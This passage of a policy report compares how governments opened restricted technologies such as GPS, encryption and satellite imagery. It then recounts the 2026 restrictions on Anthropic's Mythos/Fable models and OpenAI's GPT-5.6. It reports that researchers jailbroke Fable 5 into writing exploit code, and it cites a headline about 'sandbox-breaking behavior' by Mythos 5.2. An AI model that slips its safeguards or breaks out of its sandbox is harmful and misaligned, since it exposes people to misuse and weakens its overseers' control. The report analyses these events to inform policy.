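The NSF's rule had a different purpose from the restrictions on GPS, encryption and satellite images, which officials imposed because an enemy or a criminal might misuse them. The NSF limited use of its backbone because the agency was helping to pay for it and other networks were using it free. Kahin put the NSF's share at less than $3 million of an annual cost of about $10 million, with IBM, MCI and the state of Michigan covering the rest.

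Kahin's report names two main worries about commercial users: they might overload the network, and a free backbone might compete unfairly with companies that sold data services. It does not mention security. Overload was a real possibility, because traffic was growing by 15 to 20% a month. Wolff suggested moving email and news to private networks, which would have cut the backbone's traffic by about 30%, but growth would have cancelled that saving in two months.

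American satellite and software firms lobbied to end the limits on their products, but unfair competition also gave some firms selling network connections a reason to want the restriction kept. They could lose customers if the government let everyone use its network for free. To drop the rule, the NSF also had to end the subsidy.

The internet could do harm. In November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 hosts then connected. The NSF's rule about purposes did not protect against the worm, and DARPA responded to it by creating a team to handle such emergencies. MILNET is the closest parallel to the other three cases, because the military restricted access to it partly for security and never opened it to the public.

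The internet is therefore weak evidence about how governments come to release something they consider dangerous, but better evidence about which institutions are likely to open a technology once the danger is small or someone else is managing it. The condition it suggests is that sensitive users are separated from everyone else and control passes to a body with a civilian purpose and a reason to hand over to private suppliers.

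The military's separation from ARPANET in 1983 probably made the later opening easier, because the Defense Department could protect its own hosts without deciding who else could connect. Its 1993 plan for a second separation took the same approach, and its separate GPS signal similarly let it keep a protected service while civilians used another. But there is little evidence that the 1983 split caused the opening. The NSF built its backbone as a new network, and might have done so even if ARPANET had stayed whole. Control passed mainly by replacement, as researchers moved to the NSF's network and the Defense Department closed ARPANET.

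The second part has stronger evidence. Both agencies believed that a government network should not compete with commercial services, but they drew opposite conclusions. The Defense Communications Agency kept outsiders off ARPANET and left them to buy service elsewhere. Wolff thought the NSF should create enough demand for private companies to take over, and then leave. The difference makes sense given the agencies' jobs. The military needed a network for its own work, while the NSF needed researchers to have good connections, whoever supplied them.

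Private suppliers also had to be ready. MCI and its competitors had laid far more fibre-optic cable than they were using, so extra data traffic would bring in money at little cost. Without such companies, the NSF's withdrawal would have left universities without a network. This condition would work differently for AI, because private companies already control most access to the strongest models.

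Handing the network to private suppliers also carried risks. Kahin warned that companies would concentrate on large cities, where connections were cheap, and leave remote colleges with higher bills. The ANS dispute showed that a single company could also take over the government's position and set its own terms for connecting. The NSF had let that happen in 1990 and needed the four separate contracts to undo it.

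## Which conditions the four cases share

The National Science Foundation (NSF) could leave its network because private companies were ready to take over, while the Defense Department gave up the GPS error only when it had another way to deny the signal to an enemy. The four openings had no single obvious cause. They do suggest six conditions that may have helped:

- The restrictor has a narrower tool that protects most of what the restriction protected.
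- Outsiders can cheaply reproduce the technology or cancel the restriction.
- Suppliers abroad, beyond the restrictor's control, sell an equivalent.
- The government separates sensitive users from everyone else and hands control to a civilian body.
- Organised civilian users or sellers lose money because of the restriction.
- Someone with authority over the restricting agency can overrule it.

The table scores each condition at the time of the main opening: May 2000 for GPS, January 2000 for encryption, the 2020 rules for satellite images, and 1995 for the research networks. The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably put several of them one step higher or lower.

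| Condition | GPS | Encryption | Satellite images | Research networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower tool | Yes: regional jamming | No: key recovery failed | Partly: shutter control and temporary limits remained for satellites without foreign equivalents | No: the NSF was protecting a subsidy, which it ended |
| Cheap reproduction | Partly: surveyors could cancel the error, but hikers could not | Yes: anyone could copy a program or type one in from a book | No: a supplier needs its own satellite | Partly: the methods were public, but lines and equipment cost money |
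| Supply from abroad | No: Galileo was still a plan | Yes: over 800 foreign products, though few people used them | Yes, for most satellites | No: the competing suppliers were American |
| Separation of users and transfer of control | Partly: the military had its own signal but kept control of the system | Partly: licensing moved to the Commerce Department, but suspects and everyone else used the same products | Partly: a civilian agency issued the licences, but had done so from the start | Yes: the military moved to MILNET, and the NSF and then companies served everyone else |
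| Organised civilians losing money | Yes: equipment makers and aviation | Yes: software firms and online merchants | Yes: satellite operators | Partly: companies wanted access, but some network providers wanted the limit kept |
| Authority able to overrule | Yes: the President, who set a deadline in 1996 | Yes: the White House acted despite police and intelligence objections | Partly: the Commerce Department wrote the rule but must accept Defense or State findings on temporary limits | Yes: Congress, though the NSF did not need overruling |

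### Openings that lacked a condition

A technology could be opened to the public without a narrower tool that worked, an equivalent foreign supply, or cheap reproduction. Encryption was opened even though the narrower tool, key recovery, had failed. GPS and the research networks were opened without an equivalent foreign supply, and satellite images were opened although satellites are expensive to reproduce.

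Most of the conditions also existed for years without producing an opening. People could copy Pretty Good Privacy from 1991, but the government kept most of its encryption controls until 2000. The Federal Aviation Administration awarded its contract for nationwide GPS corrections five years before the military stopped adding the error. Civilian control didn't guarantee a prompt opening either. The Commerce Department ran encryption licensing for three years before the 2000 relaxation, and a civilian agency licensed imaging satellites for decades before the government lifted most of the operating limits. It is harder to tell whether a narrower tool was ever available but unused, because the Defense Department has not said when its regional jamming first worked.

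All four cases had, at least partly, organised groups that lost out under the restriction and an authority that could overrule the agency behind it. Having such an authority explains little, however, because a President or Congress can overrule almost any agency, including those whose restrictions lasted. The authority's willingness to do so varied. The White House clearly acted against the security agencies only in the encryption case. For GPS, Clinton himself set the deadline for ending the deliberate signal error, but he ended it on the Defense Secretary's recommendation.

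The losses look more important, but almost any restriction on a useful technology costs some company money. If companies also lost money under restrictions that lasted, their losses cannot by themselves explain why these four restrictions ended. Because the four cases were chosen for having opened, any feature common to restricted technologies in general will look like a cause of opening. Avoiding this mistake requires looking at restrictions that lasted or only partly eased.

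### Nuclear technology: reactors opened, enrichment did not

After the Second World War, Congress at first meant to leave basic nuclear science open. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, the first draft of the 1946 Act restricted only related technical information. Nobody could find a workable way to separate the two, so the final Act controlled nearly everything about making nuclear weapons, producing their fuel and generating nuclear power. This information is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person with no government contract.

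Eight years later, Congress partly changed its mind. American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave companies access to more information and supported helping other countries build reactors. The United States would rely on safeguards, such as inspections, to stop those countries from using the technology for weapons.

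Uranium enrichment, which increases the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, stayed closed. In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, asked four companies to stop private research it had given them permits to do on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. All four complied. Researchers may work openly on some newer enrichment methods, but only until a method shows a reasonable prospect of producing useful quantities. In 2001, the Energy Secretary restricted privately developed information about a laser enrichment method.

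Reactors and enrichment are useful to compare because the same law and agency covered both, and companies were interested in both. One difference was that the government was willing to rely on safeguards, a narrower tool than restriction, for reactors but not for enrichment, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, told the Senate in 1945 that getting the uranium or plutonium had been harder than building the bomb. An enrichment plant would therefore give a country the hardest part of making one.

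The comparison is imperfect, because the companies that wanted power reactors were probably a much stronger lobby than four firms researching centrifuges. Safeguards on reactors also fell far short of replacing secrecy, and Congress opened reactors knowing that some of the danger would remain. Officials generally accepted that reactors would bring a country closer to making weapons, and a speaker at a 1965 panel on classification said that the civilian programme had made the extra cost of a weapon "considerably lower".

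Foreign supply did not force governments to open uranium enrichment to the public either. Other countries learned to enrich uranium, but most of them did not want to spread the ability. After India's nuclear test in 1974, nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Foreign supply therefore meets the condition only if suppliers are willing to sell, as foreign encryption firms were, and their governments let them.

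### Fast GPS receivers: few civilians lose anything

The United States stopped degrading the GPS signal in 2000, but it still restricts exports of receivers that would be useful in missiles. An older version of its list of military goods, reproduced in Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV*, included receivers designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 km) at 1,000 knots (about 514 metres per second) or more.

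*U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022), prepared for a government advisory board, describes the later rules. They had no altitude limit but still controlled aircraft receivers that worked at speeds above 600 metres per second, more than twice the speed of an airliner. They also covered equipment that could decrypt the military signal or use certain antennas to resist jamming.

Few civilian users need a receiver that is controlled as a military good. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016), the vast majority of civil and commercial receivers do not meet the criteria for such control. Apart from satellite builders, then, no organised group of civilians loses much money from the speed limit. Satellite builders are affected because a satellite in low orbit moves at more than seven kilometres per second. Kim shows that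 the rules accommodate them by letting firms export receivers for spacecraft to 37 allied countries without a licence if they meet certain terms.

Supply from abroad is also limited because other governments apply the same speed limit, which comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2018) describes the regime as an arrangement among 35 nations, including most of the world's suppliers of advanced missile technology. Members agree on a common list and apply it through their own laws. However, Ruohonen and Kimppa note that China has been reluctant to join, so some buyers may be able to get fast receivers there.

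This restriction was one of the things the United States kept when it opened the GPS signal. It lasted partly because it was already narrow, and there is little pressure to remove a limit that ordinary users never notice.

### Intrusion software: the objectors won exemptions

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control group that had earlier set limits on encryption, added intrusion software to their control list. They defined it roughly as software that evades security tools to take data from a device or make the device run someone else's instructions. The controls mainly covered the systems used to deliver and direct such software, and the technology for developing it.

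When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015, it included products that companies use to find holes in their own networks. Security firms formed a coalition against the proposal, and a Google spokesperson called the rules dangerously broad and vague. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), almost 300 people and organisations commented. Many warned that the rule could cripple legitimate research. *Cybersecurity Community Beware*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, recounts that Congress made senior officials testify and pressed them to renegotiate.

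The United States withdrew the proposal and went back to the other members. It wanted to remove the whole concept of intrusion software from the list but got only exceptions, Ruohonen and Kimppa write. From December 2017, the controls on technology no longer covered information exchanged to report a security hole or respond to an attack. The revised American rules took effect in March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*.

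Under these rules, firms can send the controlled products to most countries without a licence. The exemption does not cover certain governments, or sales where the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without the owner's permission. The rules do not apply to software that anyone can freely download. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 980 export shipments in 2020, worth $39.1 million, in the categories that already existed. Only 120 of them, worth $1.9 million, would have needed a licence under the new rules. These figures leave out the newly created categories, so they do not measure the full burden.

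Most of the conditions that helped to open encryption were present here too. Outsiders could copy the software, organised companies stood to lose money, and the arrangement did not bind suppliers in Brazil, China and Israel, which were outside it in 2019. But the civilian side was split. In the 1990s, human rights campaigners and industry had both wanted strong encryption to spread. This time, human rights groups had asked for the new controls because repressive governments were using surveillance tools. EFF, which had built the code-breaking machine in 1998, joined industry in opposing the controls.

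No single authority could end the restriction, either. Congress could press American officials to reopen the negotiations, but neither Congress nor the President could remove an item from the list, because that required agreement among many governments. Like any member, the United States could have declined to enforce the item at home, but by 2021 it had less reason to do so because the revised text resolved the main complaints of its security companies.

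### What the comparison adds

The restrictions that lasted suggest that two conditions were both necessary for opening a technology. The general restriction had to become less valuable to whoever imposed it, because of a narrower tool, easy copying, foreign sellers or a private replacement. Organised civilians also had to keep losing enough money to push for a change. Enrichment seems to have lacked the first condition, because secrecy still protected a great deal. Fast GPS receivers lacked the second, and the revised intrusion-software rules left much smaller civilian losses.

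This explanation fits the cases, but conditions are easy to score generously when the outcome is known. If Clinton had kept the GPS error until 2006, the same jamming tests in 2000 might now look like an unfinished substitute. Three comparison cases are also very few. A fairer test would take every item that entered the Wassenaar lists in a given period, score the conditions a few years later, and only then look up what happened to each item. Ruohonen and Kimppa describe the lists as both expanding and loosening over time, so such a test should include plenty of items whose controls were loosened and plenty whose controls were not.

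### How long the openings took and what they left closed

The NSF's written limits on the use of its backbone lasted about seven years and the deliberate error in GPS signals about ten, while the controls on encryption and satellite images each lasted more than 25 years. Restrictions ended soonest where the agency imposing them had the least to lose by the end. The NSF wanted to stop running the backbone, and the Defense Department could use jammers instead of the GPS error. Encryption opened slowly partly because the intelligence agencies never got the substitute they wanted for the controls.

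Officials could also loosen the imagery and encryption rules in small steps, which may have kept both in place longer. Letting companies sell slightly sharper images, or encryption with slightly longer keys, met some of the demand without settling whether to keep the restrictions. The military could have reduced the GPS error gradually too, but the government removed it in one night.

The restrictions the government kept after each opening usually applied to particular buyers, places or capabilities, such as the seven countries barred from American encryption or a region where the military might jam GPS. The exception was the research backbone, which the NSF closed altogether.

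Some partial openings also came fairly quickly. Congress opened reactor technology eight years after the 1946 Act, and Wassenaar members narrowed the intrusion-software controls four years after adopting them. By contrast, the government was still adding enrichment information to the restricted category 55 years after the Act.

### Whether the restrictions failed or bought time

One reading of this record is that the restrictions failed. They harmed ordinary users and American companies, while the people they were meant to stop found ways around them, until the government gave in. Another reading is that the restrictions were useful because they slowed adversaries until the government was prepared and could drop them.

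Encryption fits the first reading better, because the government relaxed the controls without getting key recovery, although weak encryption in mass-market software probably helped intelligence agencies in the meantime. GPS fits the second reading better, because the Defense Department kept the error until it could jam the signal regionally. The 2020 imagery rules explicitly used restrictions to gain time, with a three-year limit on most temporary conditions. The NSF's rule fits neither, because it rationed a subsidised network and was never meant to slow an enemy.

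The strongest example of restriction gaining time predates any law on nuclear secrecy. In 1940 physicists in the United States, led by Leo Szilard, voluntarily held back papers on splitting uranium atoms. One of the papers showed that graphite would work very well as a reactor moderator, the material that slows down neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. German scientists made similar measurements but got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Nobody can say how much delay the secrecy caused, because the Germans might have failed for other reasons.

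Secrecy was also imperfect, and it slowed the side that imposed it. Shortly after a Princeton physicist withheld a paper on making plutonium, other American scientists published a report that hinted at the same possibility, and Britain formally protested. A Russian expert noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing articles about the atomic nucleus and concluded that the work had become secret. Two of the Americans overseeing the early research were so secretive with their own colleagues that they probably delayed the American bomb significantly. The time gained from a restriction is therefore the delay it causes an adversary minus the delay it causes its own side.

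A calm period after a restriction ended does not show whether the restriction had become nearly useless or another measure had successfully replaced it. The United States did not bring back its deliberate GPS error even after September 11, 2001, but the error may have been nearly useless by 2000, or jamming may have replaced it successfully.

Records of what adversaries used while a restriction was in force would be more informative. For encryption, intelligence agencies' files could show how many of their targets were using weak export products in each year of the 1990s. If most had already switched to strong encryption by 1996, the last few years of controls achieved very little. For GPS, we would need to know when regional jamming first worked. A date in early 2000 would fit the view that the restriction gained time until a replacement was ready, while a date in 1997 would mean the military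 kept the error three years longer than it needed to. Much of this evidence is probably still secret.

For satellite images, it would help to know what the Defense Department did during the three years before most of the temporary conditions expired in 2023. It may have learned to hide sensitive activity from the new satellites, or it may have been unable to justify an extension. The licensing agency also conceded that its rules had arguably driven some operators abroad. If that made foreign competitors appear sooner, the restriction shortened the delay it was supposed to provide. A rough way to measure this effect would be to compare when foreign firms entered markets that the United States restricted and similar markets that it left open.

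## How access to advanced AI was restricted and widened in 2026

The US government's restrictions on AI models in 2026 were much shorter than those on GPS, encryption or satellite images. It required export licences for two Anthropic models for 18 days in June, and OpenAI withheld a new model from the public for 13 days at the government's request. The developers' own limits have lasted longer. By November anyone could pay to use Anthropic's most capable model for most kinds of work, but the company let only selected organisations use it with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity or biology.

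Neither company published the weights of these models. Each step therefore changed who could use a hosted service, which the developer could still withdraw.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the general public could use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Not the new model |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for selected partners | A guarded version |
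| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign users, and Anthropic switches both models off | Neither model |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI shows GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers | None of these models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | A guarded version with a stricter filter |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | A guarded version |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | A guarded version |
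| 9 November | Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | A guarded version that blocks fewer requests |

### The limited release in April

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview and gave the public no access. The model could find many software vulnerabilities without human help, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general use, according to *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (Çelebi, 2026). Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of network defenders and suppliers of critical software, through its Project Glasswing programme.

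No government had ordered the restriction. Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. The Defense Department had similarly tied the end of the GPS error to having a substitute, although Anthropic would be judging its own safeguards and had a commercial reason to find them adequate.

OpenAI soon did something similar. At the end of April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would release GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model, to "critical cyber defenders" within days.

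Officials in Washington were worried by then. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had created a cyber weapon. Sacks blamed Amodei for the alarm but conceded that the warning had some truth to it.

### The executive order of 2 June

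The White House postponed an executive order on AI security in late May, and Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing powerful models.

The agencies were to develop secret tests of how well a model can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the NSA would use these tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with officials. The public release might come after that.

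The order also said that nothing in its section on model releases authorised a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Ten days later, with the voluntary system still unfinished, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under export law.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the public version, Fable 5, had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

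The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, meaning training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic set them to err on the side of blocking and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It said that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

Access varied widely around that average. Novelists and accountants could use practically the whole model, while security specialists whose job is to break into clients' systems got Opus 4.8 instead for much of their work, as did most biologists and chemists.

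The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers while keeping the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic could therefore match access to each user's profession instead of lifting every safeguard for all approved users.

Anthropic was selling a model of the same class as Mythos Preview to anyone less than three months after limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. The opening was partial, because Anthropic still restricted the abilities that had caused the original alarm.

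### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. In the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, so the restriction applied to some people inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees.

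Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. An exporter of encryption software in the 1990s could investigate a buyer before shipping, but an AI company receives requests continuously, many of them from other firms' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that a foreign employee could use a controlled model through a sales platform or coding tool that sends requests to it.

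The letter used a procedure that lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on two provisions:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
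- An export regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second provision concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person, whether in Canada or Russia. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

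Lawyers also doubted whether using a model over the internet is an export. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as one, as it did for encryption software in the 1990s. But someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights or the code. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the bureau power over remote access, which implies that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

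The department's best reply is probably that a rival can use distillation, collecting enough of a model's answers to copy some of its ability without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself had warned about this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover a program's source code from the finished version, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive about the existing rules, but it doesn't settle whether the rules ought to cover distillation.

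An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Members of Congress had already asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the department's letter. He said they did not have to, because such letters do not go through the process for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). His answer does not address the separate requirements for emerging technologies that the members had asked about.

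### What each side said about the reason

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company understood their concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards.

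Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute, traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several security flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only known, minor flaws, not the exploit code. Kessler would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model.

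Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry thought the directive had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

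Anthropic had an interest in the result of its tests, but others could repeat them, and Stamos's view supports the result. The tests are good evidence that the Amazon researchers had not extracted anything dangerous, but weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe, because a gap in the safeguards that lets through something harmless might also let through something worse. The safeguards were the main barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic had withheld in April. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress in a short trial towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

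Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release. It relied instead on making jailbreaks difficult, monitoring use and shutting down attacks quickly. This is a reasonable objection to the standard the government seemed to be applying, but it doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept from a hosted model.

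### What changed in 18 days

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. The difference was that the government could name the organisations that would use Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public and depended on the filter that officials doubted.

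Four days later the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's statement that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Mythos 5 did not return as widely. On 30 June Anthropic said it had restored the model for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government to add other American and foreign partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the legal requirement had ended.

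The underlying model was unchanged, but Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

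The company also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks to it quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents the commitments as the condition for lifting the controls. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic said some of the commitments reflected existing work, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained.

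Neither the new classifier nor the promises involved checking anyone's nationality. The letter had been about foreign military intelligence, but a better classifier and closer cooperation with officials resolved the dispute. The department may have chosen an export licence mainly because it was the quickest legal tool it had. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. He said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order, which the order describes as voluntary.

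### GPT-5.6 Sol: limited first, then public

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the largest called Sol. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government. AsiaOne reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers, which would have given officials more power than only receiving the names.

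OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it. It did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default because the process kept good tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. But it thought cooperating was the best route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI had received no public order like the one Anthropic received, though the letter of 12 June must have made a government request harder to refuse.

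OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). People could use them in ChatGPT, where Sol required a paid plan, and developers could build them into their own products. The delay was nearly as long as Anthropic's interruption but probably less disruptive, because few people depended on GPT-5.6 before its release, while Fable 5's customers lost a tool they were already using.

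The public again got a version with safeguards. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government-approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards during the preview. In the standard version, classifiers checked answers as the model wrote them and could pause a risky one while a larger model reviewed the conversation. OpenAI planned to give some users greater access for defensive work without opening the most sensitive abilities to everyone by default.

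OpenAI also said that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. If so, a model with roughly the abilities that Anthropic withheld in April was publicly available about three months later, though with safeguards intended to block harmful uses.

### The two versions up to November

Anthropic kept the same arrangement in its later releases. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with only the safeguards differing.

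Access widened with Fable 5.2, which blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests. But a company could also reduce blocks by accepting more risk, and users cannot easily tell which has happened.

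Organisations could now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme could also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. They could use the model's skill at finding flaws only for those tasks.

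The model behind the restricted version is no longer far ahead of Anthropic's other models in cybersecurity. In the company's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for everyday work, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic rated the two roughly equal on its other cybersecurity tests, according to Mediasat. The difference between vetted and public access is therefore mostly in what the safeguards allow. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing and most biology research, and requests for exploits still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June.

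## Whether rival and open-weight models will force access open

Anthropic and the US government can decide who uses Mythos 5, but they have no say over the models that other developers publish. In 2026 some writers took this as a reason to think that restricting American models is futile. Spelled out, the argument is:

- Governments opened strong encryption and sharp satellite images because other suppliers could provide the same thing.
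- Other developers can provide AI comparable to the restricted American models.
- Restricting the American models will therefore fail, or stop serving any purpose.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models to encryption. They say the controls of the 1990s failed, and that the usual lesson is that export controls struggle against software people can copy at almost no cost. They think open-weight models raise the same problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They point out that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years in which Washington tightened its limits on AI chips for China. This is some evidence for their view, but nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved with all the chips they wanted.

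History only partly supports the claim that rival suppliers force access open. Foreign supply weakened the encryption controls but did not end them by itself, and it counts under the imagery rules only if ordinary customers can readily get the data. The effect of rival AI models will therefore depend partly on how good they are, how soon they arrive and who can use them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

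Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first closed model that scored as high on the same tests and counting the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November. The model matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so it was 64 days behind. The lag grows until a better open-weight model is released. None had appeared by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days.

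Others have used different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of general ability. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on cybersecurity, and Barry tested its successor, GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

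| Source | Date (2026) | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
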